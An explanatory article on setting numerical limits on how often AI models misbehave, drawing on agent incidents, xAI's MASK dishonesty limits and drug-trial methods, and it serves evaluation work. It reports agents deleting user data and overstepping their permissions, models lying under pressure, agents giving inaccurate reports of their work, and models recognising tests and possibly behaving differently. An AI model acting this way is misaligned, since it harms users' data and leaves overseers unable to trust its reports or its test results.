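# Setting pass/fail limits on how often an AI model misbehaves

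## What a limit on misbehaviour consists of

A misbehaviour limit is a rule that lets a company release an AI model only if the model rarely enough commits a specified kind of misbehaviour, such as lying to a user, cheating on a task or deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. Testers would run the model many times, count the failures and compare the result with a number fixed beforehand. Regulators already apply similar pass/fail tests to medicines and car exhausts.

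A *scenario* is a situation given to the model in a test, such as a conversation or a task with tools. A *run* is one complete attempt at a scenario. The *misbehaviour rate* is the share of runs in which the model does the unwanted thing, and researchers call the underlying tendency a *propensity*. The *limit* is the highest misbehaviour rate at which the rule allows release.

### Why behaviour comes as a rate

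A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the scores are converted to probabilities, and the software commonly draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible passages of just 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are extremely improbable, but an action with a probability of one in ten thousand, which a developer will almost never see in a demonstration, will occur every day in a popular product.

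The effect grows when the model works as an *agent*, meaning that software turns its output into actions (a search, a file edit, a command) and feeds the results back to it for the next step. One different word early on can lead to a different command, whose result changes the rest of the work. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, with ten runs per task for each configuration, and found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the outcome varied between attempts on more than a third of the tasks.

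Results can vary between runs even with the random draw switched off. Setting a model's "temperature" to zero makes the software always take the highest-scoring token, yet Bjarnason and colleagues still saw scores change from one run to the next. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of agents that build websites, 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two equivalent sets of runs at temperature zero. Small numerical differences inside the servers can change which token scores highest. Web pages also change, databases fill up, and services time out. Long tasks give such differences more chances to add up. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in business software, the same agent scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

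Those experiments measured success at a task, but misbehaviour varies in the same way. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the incident offline with a test suite that shared the live database, so an agent checking its own work would wipe the records. Current models did so in about half of the runs, but never in 15 control runs where the tests used a temporary database. Across 108 such rebuilds of real incidents, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs, against at most 1% in the controls. The team then repeated 15 of the rebuilds 30 times each with one model, and harm occurred in exactly the same rebuilds as before. Individual runs were unpredictable, but the tendency to cause harm was stable enough to measure, which a limit requires.

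The rate also depends on the circumstances in which the model works. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless chores, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which the agent did more than the user had asked. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs when the prompt contained a passage spelling out what the agent was allowed to touch, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that passage and changed nothing else. One underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which company's agent software it ran inside. A misbehaviour rate therefore describes a model together with its instructions, its software and a particular mix of scenarios.

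The mix also explains how the same product can have both an alarming rate and a reassuring one. Suppose an agent meets a trap like Replit's shared database in one session out of 5,000, destroys data in half of those sessions, and behaves perfectly in all the others. Its rate is 1 in 2 in sessions with the trap and 1 in 10,000 overall.

### Misbehaviour rates and capabilities

A *capability* is what a model can do when it tries, whereas a *propensity* is what it tends to do. A model can easily have a capability without the propensity to use it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

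Capabilities and propensities also call for different evidence. One success shows that a model can do something, but a single run can't establish how often it will. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) that more of a capability helps with a task or at least does no harm, whereas a propensity can do damage by being too strong or too weak. For example, an agent cleaning up a disk can destroy people's work if it deletes too freely, but it is useless if it refuses to delete anything.

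A test that combines misbehaviour and task success in one score can hide a change in either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that family of models, includes a test in which coding agents must finish a task without overwriting changes that a user has made. The new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, down from 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But both models scored 0.44 on the combined measure, which also required getting the task right. Tests of task success alone reveal even less about misbehaviour. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents made unintended changes to code in up to 59% of cases while appearing to complete their work.

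Most company safety policies began with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra precautions apply. This made sense because a model that cannot help build a weapon will not do so by accident, on its own initiative or at a criminal's request, so a finding that it lacks the ability covers both misuse and misbehaviour. While models remained well short of dangerous abilities, nobody needed to know how often they would use such abilities.

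Capabilities were also easier to measure. Success at a task usually has a clear definition, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that AI evaluation has mostly focused on it. Measuring propensities requires situations realistic enough to show what a model would ordinarily do, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an assessment of a coding model, names the difficulty of building such tests as the main obstacle. In October 2026, researchers were still building basic tools to measure propensities, such as the scoring guides and test items in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026).

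The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability fails when the model needs that ability to be useful. A coding agent, for example, has to be able to delete files, because deleting files is part of programming. A capability threshold can't separate an agent that deletes what the user wanted gone from one that deletes the user's only backup, because both can delete files and the difference is how often each does the wrong thing.

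### A coding agent with ten million sessions a day

From here on, the example is an imaginary coding agent with 10 million sessions a day, where each session counts as one run. The agent passes the limit if it deletes user data without permission in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions.

At exactly that rate, the agent would still delete somebody's data 1,000 times a day. A programmer who opened ten sessions every day would have roughly a three in ten chance of at least one such loss within a year, if the risk were the same in every session. Whether this is tolerable depends on what people lose and whether they can get it back, but a rate that looks negligible in a test report can matter a great deal at scale.

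The behaviour does occur in practice. OpenAI warned in its documentation for an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. Its later report on GPT-5.6 describes a case inside the company in which a user authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. When the agent couldn't find them, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running there and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines might have been lost.

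Published rates for real models fall on both sides of the example's limit of 0.01%. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's preview report on GPT-5.6 put destructive behaviour in simulated internal use at 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. These figures don't quite match what the rule would need, because OpenAI's July report describes a simulation that grades only the final turn of each piece of work, and a session can contain many turns.

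OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases, about 150 times the rate that Vaughan gives. But OpenAI had designed those scenarios to be adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. A test whose scenarios are chosen to provoke misbehaviour rather than to represent ordinary use is called a *stress test*. Its result cannot be used as the rate that the example's rule limits.

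### The six parts of a rule

To turn "fewer than 1 in 10,000" into a rule that a product can pass or fail, a regulator or company has to specify the behaviour counted, the scenarios sampled, the statistical test, the numerical limit, the safeguards against gaming and the consequence of failing.

A limit on how often a model "deletes user data without permission" needs to specify whether accidental deletions count. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI for reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the model had tried to create a temporary folder by redefining the setting that points to a user's home directory, and had deleted the home directory instead. Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake". A rule that covered only deliberate violations would record such a run as clean, even though the user's files were deleted. The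 *grader*, the person or AI model that decides whether a run contains the unwanted behaviour, needs to know before testing starts whether such runs count. Medical researchers call an outcome fixed in advance an *endpoint*. Without one, a developer can decide how to classify doubtful runs after seeing how many it can count as violations and still pass.

The scenarios should resemble the ten million daily sessions in which people will use the agent, and drawing such a sample is a separate problem. If the rule doesn't specify the scenarios, a developer can test the agent on folders that contain nothing worth losing and report a perfect score.

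A model can also pass by luck. An agent that deleted data in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, ten times the limit, would still have about a 60% chance of completing 500 test runs without a deletion. Approving a model whose true rate is above the limit is a *false pass*, and rejecting one whose true rate is below it is a *false fail*. A statistical test sets how many runs the tester must make and how much doubt may remain.

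A statistical test usually produces an *upper confidence bound*, the highest true rate compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. Small tests leave this bound high. Wang and colleagues calculate that, at 95% confidence, 15 harmless runs are compatible with a harm rate of about 20%, and 30 harmless runs are compatible with a rate of 11%. A test also needs enough *power*, the probability that it passes a model that is safer than the limit by a stated amount. Otherwise, good models will fail too often. If the rule doesn't require a statistical test, a developer can stop after a few lucky runs and claim a pass.

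The number is the part of a limit that people argue about, and reports on AI models often omit it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and added that the absolute rates remained low. That may be true, but "low" doesn't commit the developer to a maximum rate. Unless the number is set in advance, the developer decides what is acceptable after seeing the result.

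Safeguards against gaming keep the test score representative of the model's behaviour in use. The experiment by Qu and colleagues shows that a small change to the prompts can be enough to make the score misleading. A developer free to write the test prompts could list the permitted files in every one and might record no violations. The developer could also train the model on the test scenarios. A *held-out test* prevents this by keeping its scenarios secret from the developer. *Test recognition*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is harder to address, and OpenAI lists it among the limitations of its results for GPT-6 Astra. Without such safeguards, a pass may show only that the model behaves well in tests.

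Finally, failing must have a consequence, or a developer could publish a failing score and release the agent anyway. The rule might block the release, delay it until the developer has fixed and retested the agent, or permit it under restrictions. Restrictions can substantially reduce misbehaviour. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval, the model's rate of destructive actions in the adversarial scenarios fell from 2.9% to 0.0%.

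## Limits in company policies today

In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a release policy with two numerical limits, one of them on how often a model lies. Within a week it reported a score far above that limit for a model it was releasing. It later changed the test, and since June 2026 its policy has contained neither limit. xAI now decides whether to release a model by judging the evidence as a whole, as Anthropic does.

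### The two limits of August 2025

xAI (2025) set out the limits in a *Risk Management Framework* dated 20 August. Grok 4 was already on the market by then. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that it had come out in July without a system card.

The framework set one numerical limit for each of two kinds of risk. For malicious use, xAI had written a set of biology and chemistry questions with the biosecurity group SecureBio. Some were harmless, and others were restricted because the answers could help somebody make a weapon. xAI would release a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. This limit is on complying with harmful requests, and a person who is refused can keep asking. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a person who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of getting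 at least one answer.

The other risk was loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. xAI reasoned that a tendency to deceive might make this more likely, so it required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public test of honesty. The MASK score served as a *surrogate endpoint*, an easily measured outcome used in place of the one that matters.

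xAI wrote that it planned to add limits tied to other tests. It also left room for exceptions, because for some kinds of release the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with hacking abilities that it might offer to trusted defenders. Nothing in the framework obliged xAI to announce that it was making an exception.

The framework therefore named a behaviour, a set of scenarios and a number, but not a statistical test. It also didn't specify the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, and this omission turned out to matter a good deal.

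### How MASK measures lying

MASK stands for "Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge". xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a set of 1,000 questions and a three-step procedure. The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would benefit it and records its answer. The tester then asks about the same matter in a separate, neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers.

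Suppose a shop instructs a model to sell magnetic bracelets, and the model tells a customer who asks that they cure arthritis. When asked the same question neutrally, it consistently says they don't. MASK, which is designed to distinguish lies from mistakes, would count the answer to the customer as a lie. If the model had also said in the neutral setting that the bracelets work, it would be wrong but honest.

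xAI's dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model both holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. An evasive answer doesn't count as a lie, and neither does a false answer on a subject where the model's neutral answers vary. A model with no stable view on half of the questions therefore couldn't score above 50%, even if it lied on all the others.

MASK is also a stress test. Every question comes with pressure to lie, so its scores don't show how often a model lies in ordinary conversations. xAI wrote in its framework that its models did not show high levels of such tendencies in real-world settings, but it gave no figures. A limit of 1 in 2 is less extreme for a stress test than for everyday use, but it is still very permissive, because a model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and pass.

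### The first scores

Grok 4 scored 43%, according to a model card with the same date as the framework. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI had tested the final version of the model with the same method it used for Grok 4, and on 1,000 questions, a score 22 points over the limit is too high to be due to chance. xAI released the model anyway and did not mention the limit in the card.

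xAI did give reasons for the release. It intended the model for coding agents and did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant, so it judged that the MASK result did not "currently pose serious concerns". The model was also weaker than Grok 4 in every category of dangerous ability that xAI measured. xAI suggested that the high score might be partly explained by its safety training, which had taught the model to answer every query that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited.

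The argument from intended use has some merit, because xAI ran MASK without the software that turns the model into a coding agent, so the test conditions differed from the product's main use. But xAI chose to run its general safety tests because people could also use the model for ordinary chat, and the framework had no exemption for coding models. If MASK is the wrong test for coding models, a policy can specify a different one beforehand, whereas xAI raised the point in the same document as the failing score.

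*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that xAI had not directly acknowledged breaking its own rule. It also questioned why a policy on loss of control would treat coding agents as less of a concern. The question seems fair, because an agent that can run commands has more ways to escape supervision than a chatbot does.

The essay's larger objection was to the test itself, which a model with hidden goals might pass by behaving honestly, either to win its developer's trust or because it had noticed the test. MASK detects models that put being helpful ahead of being honest, which is a real but different fault. xAI had conceded part of this in the framework, warning that a model able to recognise a test environment might change its behaviour.

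In September, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported that the model lied on 47% of the questions when it reasoned before replying and on 63% when it answered directly. The second rate was over the limit, which this card doesn't mention either. xAI then added three sentences to the system prompt, telling the model to be truthful and to remind users of the truth if they asked for incorrect information. The rates fell to 21% and 54%.

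xAI reported that the system prompt it actually deployed contained no explicit instruction of this kind, although its framework had listed such instructions among its safeguards. It recommended that developers who needed a truthful model add them and keep reasoning switched on. A company could therefore report 21% or 47% for the same model in the same mode, depending on which prompt it tested.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, gives results with the production prompt. The model scored 49% with reasoning and 46% without, so it passed in both modes, though only just in one of them. If the 1,000 questions count as a random sample with one run each, a score of 49% has an upper confidence bound of about 52% at 95% confidence. A rule that required the bound to stay under the limit would have failed the model in that mode. Both scores were worse than Grok 4's 43%, even though xAI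 reported that training for honesty had reduced the rate at which Grok 4.1 lied. The card doesn't include a score from before that training.

It is harder to tell whether xAI met its other limit. The cards for Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast give results for harmful requests in general, but none for the restricted biology and chemistry questions. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported that its input filter missed 3% of restricted biology prompts and none of the chemistry ones. When the prompts included text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20% of the biology prompts and 12% of the chemistry ones. The share of questions the model answered could be lower, because it may still refuse a question that gets past the filter. The framework also didn't specify whether the limit of 1 in 20 applied to people trying to get around the safeguards, which could decide whether the system passed.

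xAI also used the Grok 4.1 card to correct a mistake it had found in earlier cards. It had described its general refusal test as multilingual, but because of a wrong setting, the reported results came from the English prompts alone. Errors like this matter because a limit is only as reliable as the tests used to check whether a model meets it.

### A changed test and a new policy

In December 2025 xAI replaced its policy with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which xAI (2025) described as complying with California's new law on transparency in frontier AI. The framework kept both limits and the allowance for releases whose benefits outweigh the risks. xAI repeated its plan to add more limits but had not added any.

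In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* reported a dishonesty rate of 27% on "a modified version" of MASK, without describing the modification. The results table listed this beside 43% for Grok 4, the same figure xAI had published for the original test, and xAI concluded that the new model was significantly more honest. Readers can't tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the modification, though the conclusion may be right. xAI gave no score for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because MASK has to replace the system prompts those copies depend on.

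The same card shows that the limits covered little of a model's behaviour. In AgentDojo, which tests whether hostile text can hijack an agent, 33% of attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded, up from the 2% xAI had reported for Grok 4. The policy set no limit on hijacking, so the increase did not affect whether the model passed.

The next version of the policy took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) still lists deception among the behaviours it measures and trains against, but the document no longer includes the two limits or mentions MASK, and it doesn't explain why xAI removed the limits.

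Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, by which time the company was doing business as SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5, dated six days later, gave a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on MASK-Rectified, a test that uses a dataset derived from MASK but grades answers differently. A false statement no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows that it is.

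There is a good case for this correction, since an actor who speaks a false line is not lying. But the boundary is hard to draw, because the model selling bracelets is playing a salesperson and the customer may still believe what it says about arthritis. SpaceXAI did not publish how many answers the new grading reclassified, or a score for Grok 4.5 on the original MASK. The drop from 27% to 0.67% could therefore reflect a more honest model, different questions, more lenient grading or a mix of these.

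SpaceXAI also described the score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The score worsened with Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for that model was first dated 12 August, and a revision five days later corrected the results for MASK and three other tests. The revised card gives a rate of 1.90%, almost three times the rate for Grok 4.5, and doesn't show the figure it replaced.

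| Date of card | Model | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 | MASK | 43% |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast | MASK | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| 14 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
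| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% after correction |

### Decisions by overall judgement

xAI's June 2026 policy describes what replaced the limits. For each serious risk, the company gathers background information such as records of past incidents, tests the model, works out scenarios in which harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for safety. Experts' attempts to make the model misbehave also count as evidence. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. If xAI finds a risk unacceptable, it can restrict who may use the model, add controls or repeat the assessment, and it undertakes not to release the model until the risk is acceptable.

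The policy refers to risk tiers and thresholds but gives no numbers for them. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 card still reports that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The card includes the scores, but readers can't check the comparison without the thresholds.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also relies on judgement rather than a numerical cut-off. It covers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic assesses the factors that make up this risk, and that month it raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low". In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review that accepted parts of the report and disputed others.

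Dividing the risk into factors lets a reviewer agree with one step of the argument and challenge another. But a critic who convinced every reader that Anthropic had been too optimistic about one factor might still be unable to show that the rating should have been higher or that a release should have stopped, because no published number sets the threshold for either.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind ask for a written safety argument before release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced *safety cases*, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case before public release once a model reaches a "critical capability level",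 an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. The model's ability triggers that review, regardless of how often the model misbehaves.

A safety case can include a measured rate. The developer of the imaginary coding agent could argue that the agent deletes data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions, that backups make most deletions reversible, and that a monitor stops the worst commands. Reviewers would decide whether the whole argument was convincing. They might sensibly accept a higher deletion rate if the backups were better, so no particular rate would oblige the company to hold the agent back.

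### What an outsider can check

The main advantage of a numerical limit is that outsiders can check it, as the case of Grok Code Fast 1 shows. Anyone who had read two public documents could compare the model's 71.9% with the 50% limit and see that it had failed, without access to the model or technical training. xAI's reasons therefore had to justify an exception to a rule. Under the June 2026 policy, the same score would not breach any published limit. xAI could present the same reasons as part of its overall judgement, and a critic would have to argue that the judgement was poor.

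That advantage lasts only while the test stays the same. A company can make an unchanged limit much easier to meet by replacing questions or changing what counts as a lie. Tests do need repair, and MASK may well have treated harmless role-play as dishonesty. But the developer could run the old and new versions on the same model and publish both scores, which for Grok 4.5 would have meant adding one row to a table. Readers could then separate the effect of the repair from any improvement in the model.

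A number can also be easy to check but measure the wrong thing. The Grok 4.5 card includes a second test of truthfulness, in which SpaceXAI compared what a coding agent said it had done with the state of the files. The agent's reports were fully true 84% of the time. Some of the other 16% may have been honest mistakes, so that figure isn't a rate of lying. Yet a programmer deciding whether to trust the agent's reports would learn more from the 16% than from the 0.67%. The Grok 4.6 card doesn't include this test.

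Evidence that undermines a score is easier to account for with judgement than with a fixed limit. In xAI's automated audit of Grok 4.20, the rate at which the model voiced suspicion of being tested was 9%, and xAI cautioned that it might also notice without saying so. Reviewers using judgement can give less weight to good results from such a model. A fixed limit allows for this only if its drafters anticipated it.

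Reviewers who are allowed to discount a reassuring result may also be allowed to discount an alarming one. xAI set aside an alarming MASK score for Grok Code Fast 1 because of the model's intended use. Outsiders can't easily tell good reasons for doing so from convenient ones, particularly when only the company has seen all the evidence. They could judge more easily if the company stated before testing which results would lead it to withhold the model, which they can't learn from a rating of "low".

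The two approaches can work together if meeting the limit is a minimum requirement for release. Failing would block the release, and a model that passed would go to reviewers, who could still reject it on other grounds. For example, a coding agent that deleted data in 1 in 20,000 test sessions would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, but reviewers could hold it back if it seemed to recognise the tests. Releasing a model that failed would require a public notice giving the limit, the score and the reason for the exception. For Grok Code Fast 1, xAI published the score and the reason in one document and the limit in another.

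## Defining and grading the behaviour

Drug regulators dealt with shifting definitions long before AI developers did, and they expect a company to state exactly what it will count before it sees any results.

### What a drug trial fixes in advance

A company testing a heart drug could measure deaths, heart attacks, hospital stays or blood pressure. The more outcomes it measures, the more likely it is that at least one will improve by chance. In *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration calculates that a useless drug with a 2.5% chance of appearing to work on one outcome has about a 5% chance of appearing to work on at least one of two independent outcomes. With ten, the chance is about 22%.

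The company therefore names a *primary endpoint*, the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeded. Secondary endpoints can support further claims if the drug passes on the primary one. The company should also specify its analyses in advance, and the FDA advises against changing the plan after anyone learns which patients got the drug.

An AI developer could give itself extra chances to pass by trying several definitions of deletion. One might exclude overwritten files, and another might exclude any loss that the user reversed. Testing the same model repeatedly until it passes has a similar effect.

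In *pre-registration*, researchers deposit a dated plan with a public registry, so that readers can see where the study later departed from it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used pre-registration to study AI misbehaviour at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways once people were using it, and fixed the instructions for the AI grader that would count the cases.

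The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved its method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It later found two mistakes, both of which had favoured its own method. One had made a competing method, based on stress tests, look worse than it was. The other was a copying error that recorded a past misbehaviour rate as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

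The team tested whether its forecasts beat those from the stress tests. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the team's method had no real advantage. It was 0.13 for the first forecasts, 0.006 for the second and 0.047 after the corrections. A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as a success, but the team declined to call the last result confirmatory because it had made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The plan and the changes are public, so readers can judge this decision.

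### A specification for the coding agent

Naming an endpoint doesn't fully define what a trial measures. Suppose some patients in a painkiller trial stop taking the drug because it makes them sick. The company could include their later pain in the results, ignore it, or count them as treatment failures, and each choice could give a different result.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators and companies, addresses this in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). An *estimand* is an exact description of the effect a trial should measure. It covers the treatment, the patients, the outcome, the summary figure and *intercurrent events*, which are things that happen after treatment starts and change what the outcome means or whether it exists. Each of these has a counterpart for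 the imaginary coding agent.

| Part of the estimand | In a drug trial | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The drug and any therapy given with it | The model in its released software, with the standard system prompt and approval settings |
| Population | The patients whom the question concerns | Sessions like the ten million that users open each day |
| Variable | The outcome for each patient | Whether the agent deleted user data without permission |
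| Intercurrent events | Stopping the drug, taking another one, dying | Refusals, crashes, blocked commands, users taking over |
| Summary | For example, the difference in average pain | The share of sessions with at least one such deletion |

An estimand normally compares two treatments, and some drug-safety rules limit the ratio of their risks. The agent's limit applies to a single rate, so it doesn't need a control group.

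Deletion could mean that the agent removes or overwrites data that existed before the session began, without the user's permission. This includes accidents but not the removal of files that the agent created during the session. Permission covers only what the user named or clearly described, so GPT-5.6's removal of files from the wrong virtual machines would break the rule. The session still fails even if the user later recovers everything from a backup. ICH calls this a *treatment policy* strategy, in which the outcome counts regardless of what else happened.

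Whether an attempted deletion counts depends on what stopped it. If the released product blocks the command, users will have the same protection, so the attempt shouldn't count towards the limit. But if the tester blocked it, for example by giving the agent read-only files, nothing would have stopped it in real use, and the attempt should count as a deletion. Counting it this way is a *hypothetical* strategy, because the tester records what would have happened without the block. The developer could report attempts blocked by the product as a secondary endpoint, since some users will switch the protection off.

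The choice of unit can greatly change how many deletions a limit allows. If an average session contains 50 messages from the agent, a limit of 1 deletion in 10,000 messages would allow about 50,000 deletions a day, compared with 1,000 for a limit of 1 in 10,000 sessions. Counting by the hour would favour a slow agent, because the same number of deletions for the same work would be spread over more hours. Sessions best match what users care about, but a developer could lower the rate by splitting each one in two. The rule should therefore define a session as all the work on one user request, however often the software restarts.

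An agent that refuses every request will never delete anything. But if the tester dropped refused sessions from the count, they would be judging a cautious agent and a reckless one on different sets of sessions. ICH similarly warns about comparing only patients who stayed on their treatment, because the people who tolerate one drug may differ from those who tolerate another. Its alternative, a *principal stratum* strategy, includes only patients who would tolerate the drug, but they can be hard to identify.

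It is simpler to keep refused sessions in the count and add a second requirement, that the agent completes a stated share of ordinary tasks. When a drug must meet two requirements, the FDA calls them *co-primary endpoints* and notes that requiring both makes a good drug less likely to pass. If the drug has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has only a 64% chance of passing both, so the tester needs more runs.

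An agent that deletes its own working folder may crash the test, and a tester who discards the run as a technical fault also discards a violation. The tester should count the run unless they can show that the test equipment was at fault. If the crash left user data unreadable, the data counts as deleted. This is a *composite variable* strategy, in which the event becomes part of the outcome. If the test equipment did fail, the result is missing, and the tester should repeat the scenario and publish how often this happened.

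When a user takes over partway through, the tester can count only what the agent did up to that point, which ICH calls a *while on treatment* strategy. The tester should also report how often users took over, since an agent may have a low deletion rate only because users keep stopping it.

### Several kinds of damage in one number

A regulator may want one limit to cover deleted files, leaked passwords and disabled security settings. Drug trials often use a *composite endpoint* of this kind, which counts a patient who experiences any of several events, such as a heart attack, a stroke or death. Because the combined event is more common than any of its parts, a trial needs fewer patients to detect an effect.

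The FDA advises combining events of reasonably similar importance and always examining them separately as well. Its example is RENAAL, a trial in which the composite consisted of kidney failure, death and a doubling of creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys work badly. Among patients' first events, 52% were doublings of creatinine, 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. A reader who saw only the total could not tell that a laboratory result made up about half of it. The breakdown also omits later events, so a patient whose creatinine doubled and who then died is counted only under the doubling.

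The same thing could happen with the coding agent. Suppose one version causes 90 minor losses and wipes 10 databases per million sessions, and the next causes 40 minor losses and wipes 20 databases. The composite rate falls from 100 to 60 per million, but the worst outcome becomes twice as common. A separate, stricter limit on wiped databases would catch this, although testing it would take far more runs.

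### The drugs that corrected heartbeats and killed patients

Composite endpoints at least include the harm that matters, while surrogate endpoints only measure a substitute for it. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that relying on a surrogate can be seriously misleading.

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, including flecainide, which the FDA had approved in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm disorder, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. Suppressing the beats seemed likely to save lives, although early safety data had linked flecainide to new rhythm problems, especially in people with heart disease.

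CAST began in June 1987. Veeva's copy of the registry entry gives a planned size of 4,400 patients at 27 centres. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave them encainide, flecainide or moricizine and checked on a portable monitor whether the extra beats went away. By the end of March 1989, a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only these patients entered the main part of the trial, in which they were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo.

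So the drugs had already improved the surrogate measure in everyone who entered the comparison. Over an average follow-up of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

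Non-fatal complications, such as fainting and new heart failure, were about equally common in both groups. Comparing deaths revealed the danger, which even close monitoring of those complications might have missed.

The investigators continued with moricizine alone in a second trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they enrolled patients with weaker hearts, who were more likely to have serious rhythm problems and so had more to gain. This trial also ended early, because patients on moricizine had excess cardiac deaths in their first two weeks and there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

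The extra beats did predict death, but suppressing them with these drugs didn't prevent it. A surrogate can predict harm well and still be a bad target for treatment, because a treatment may change the surrogate without reducing the harm, or may cause harm in another way. Evidence against a surrogate also has limits. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly applied CAST's findings to patients with quite different heart conditions.

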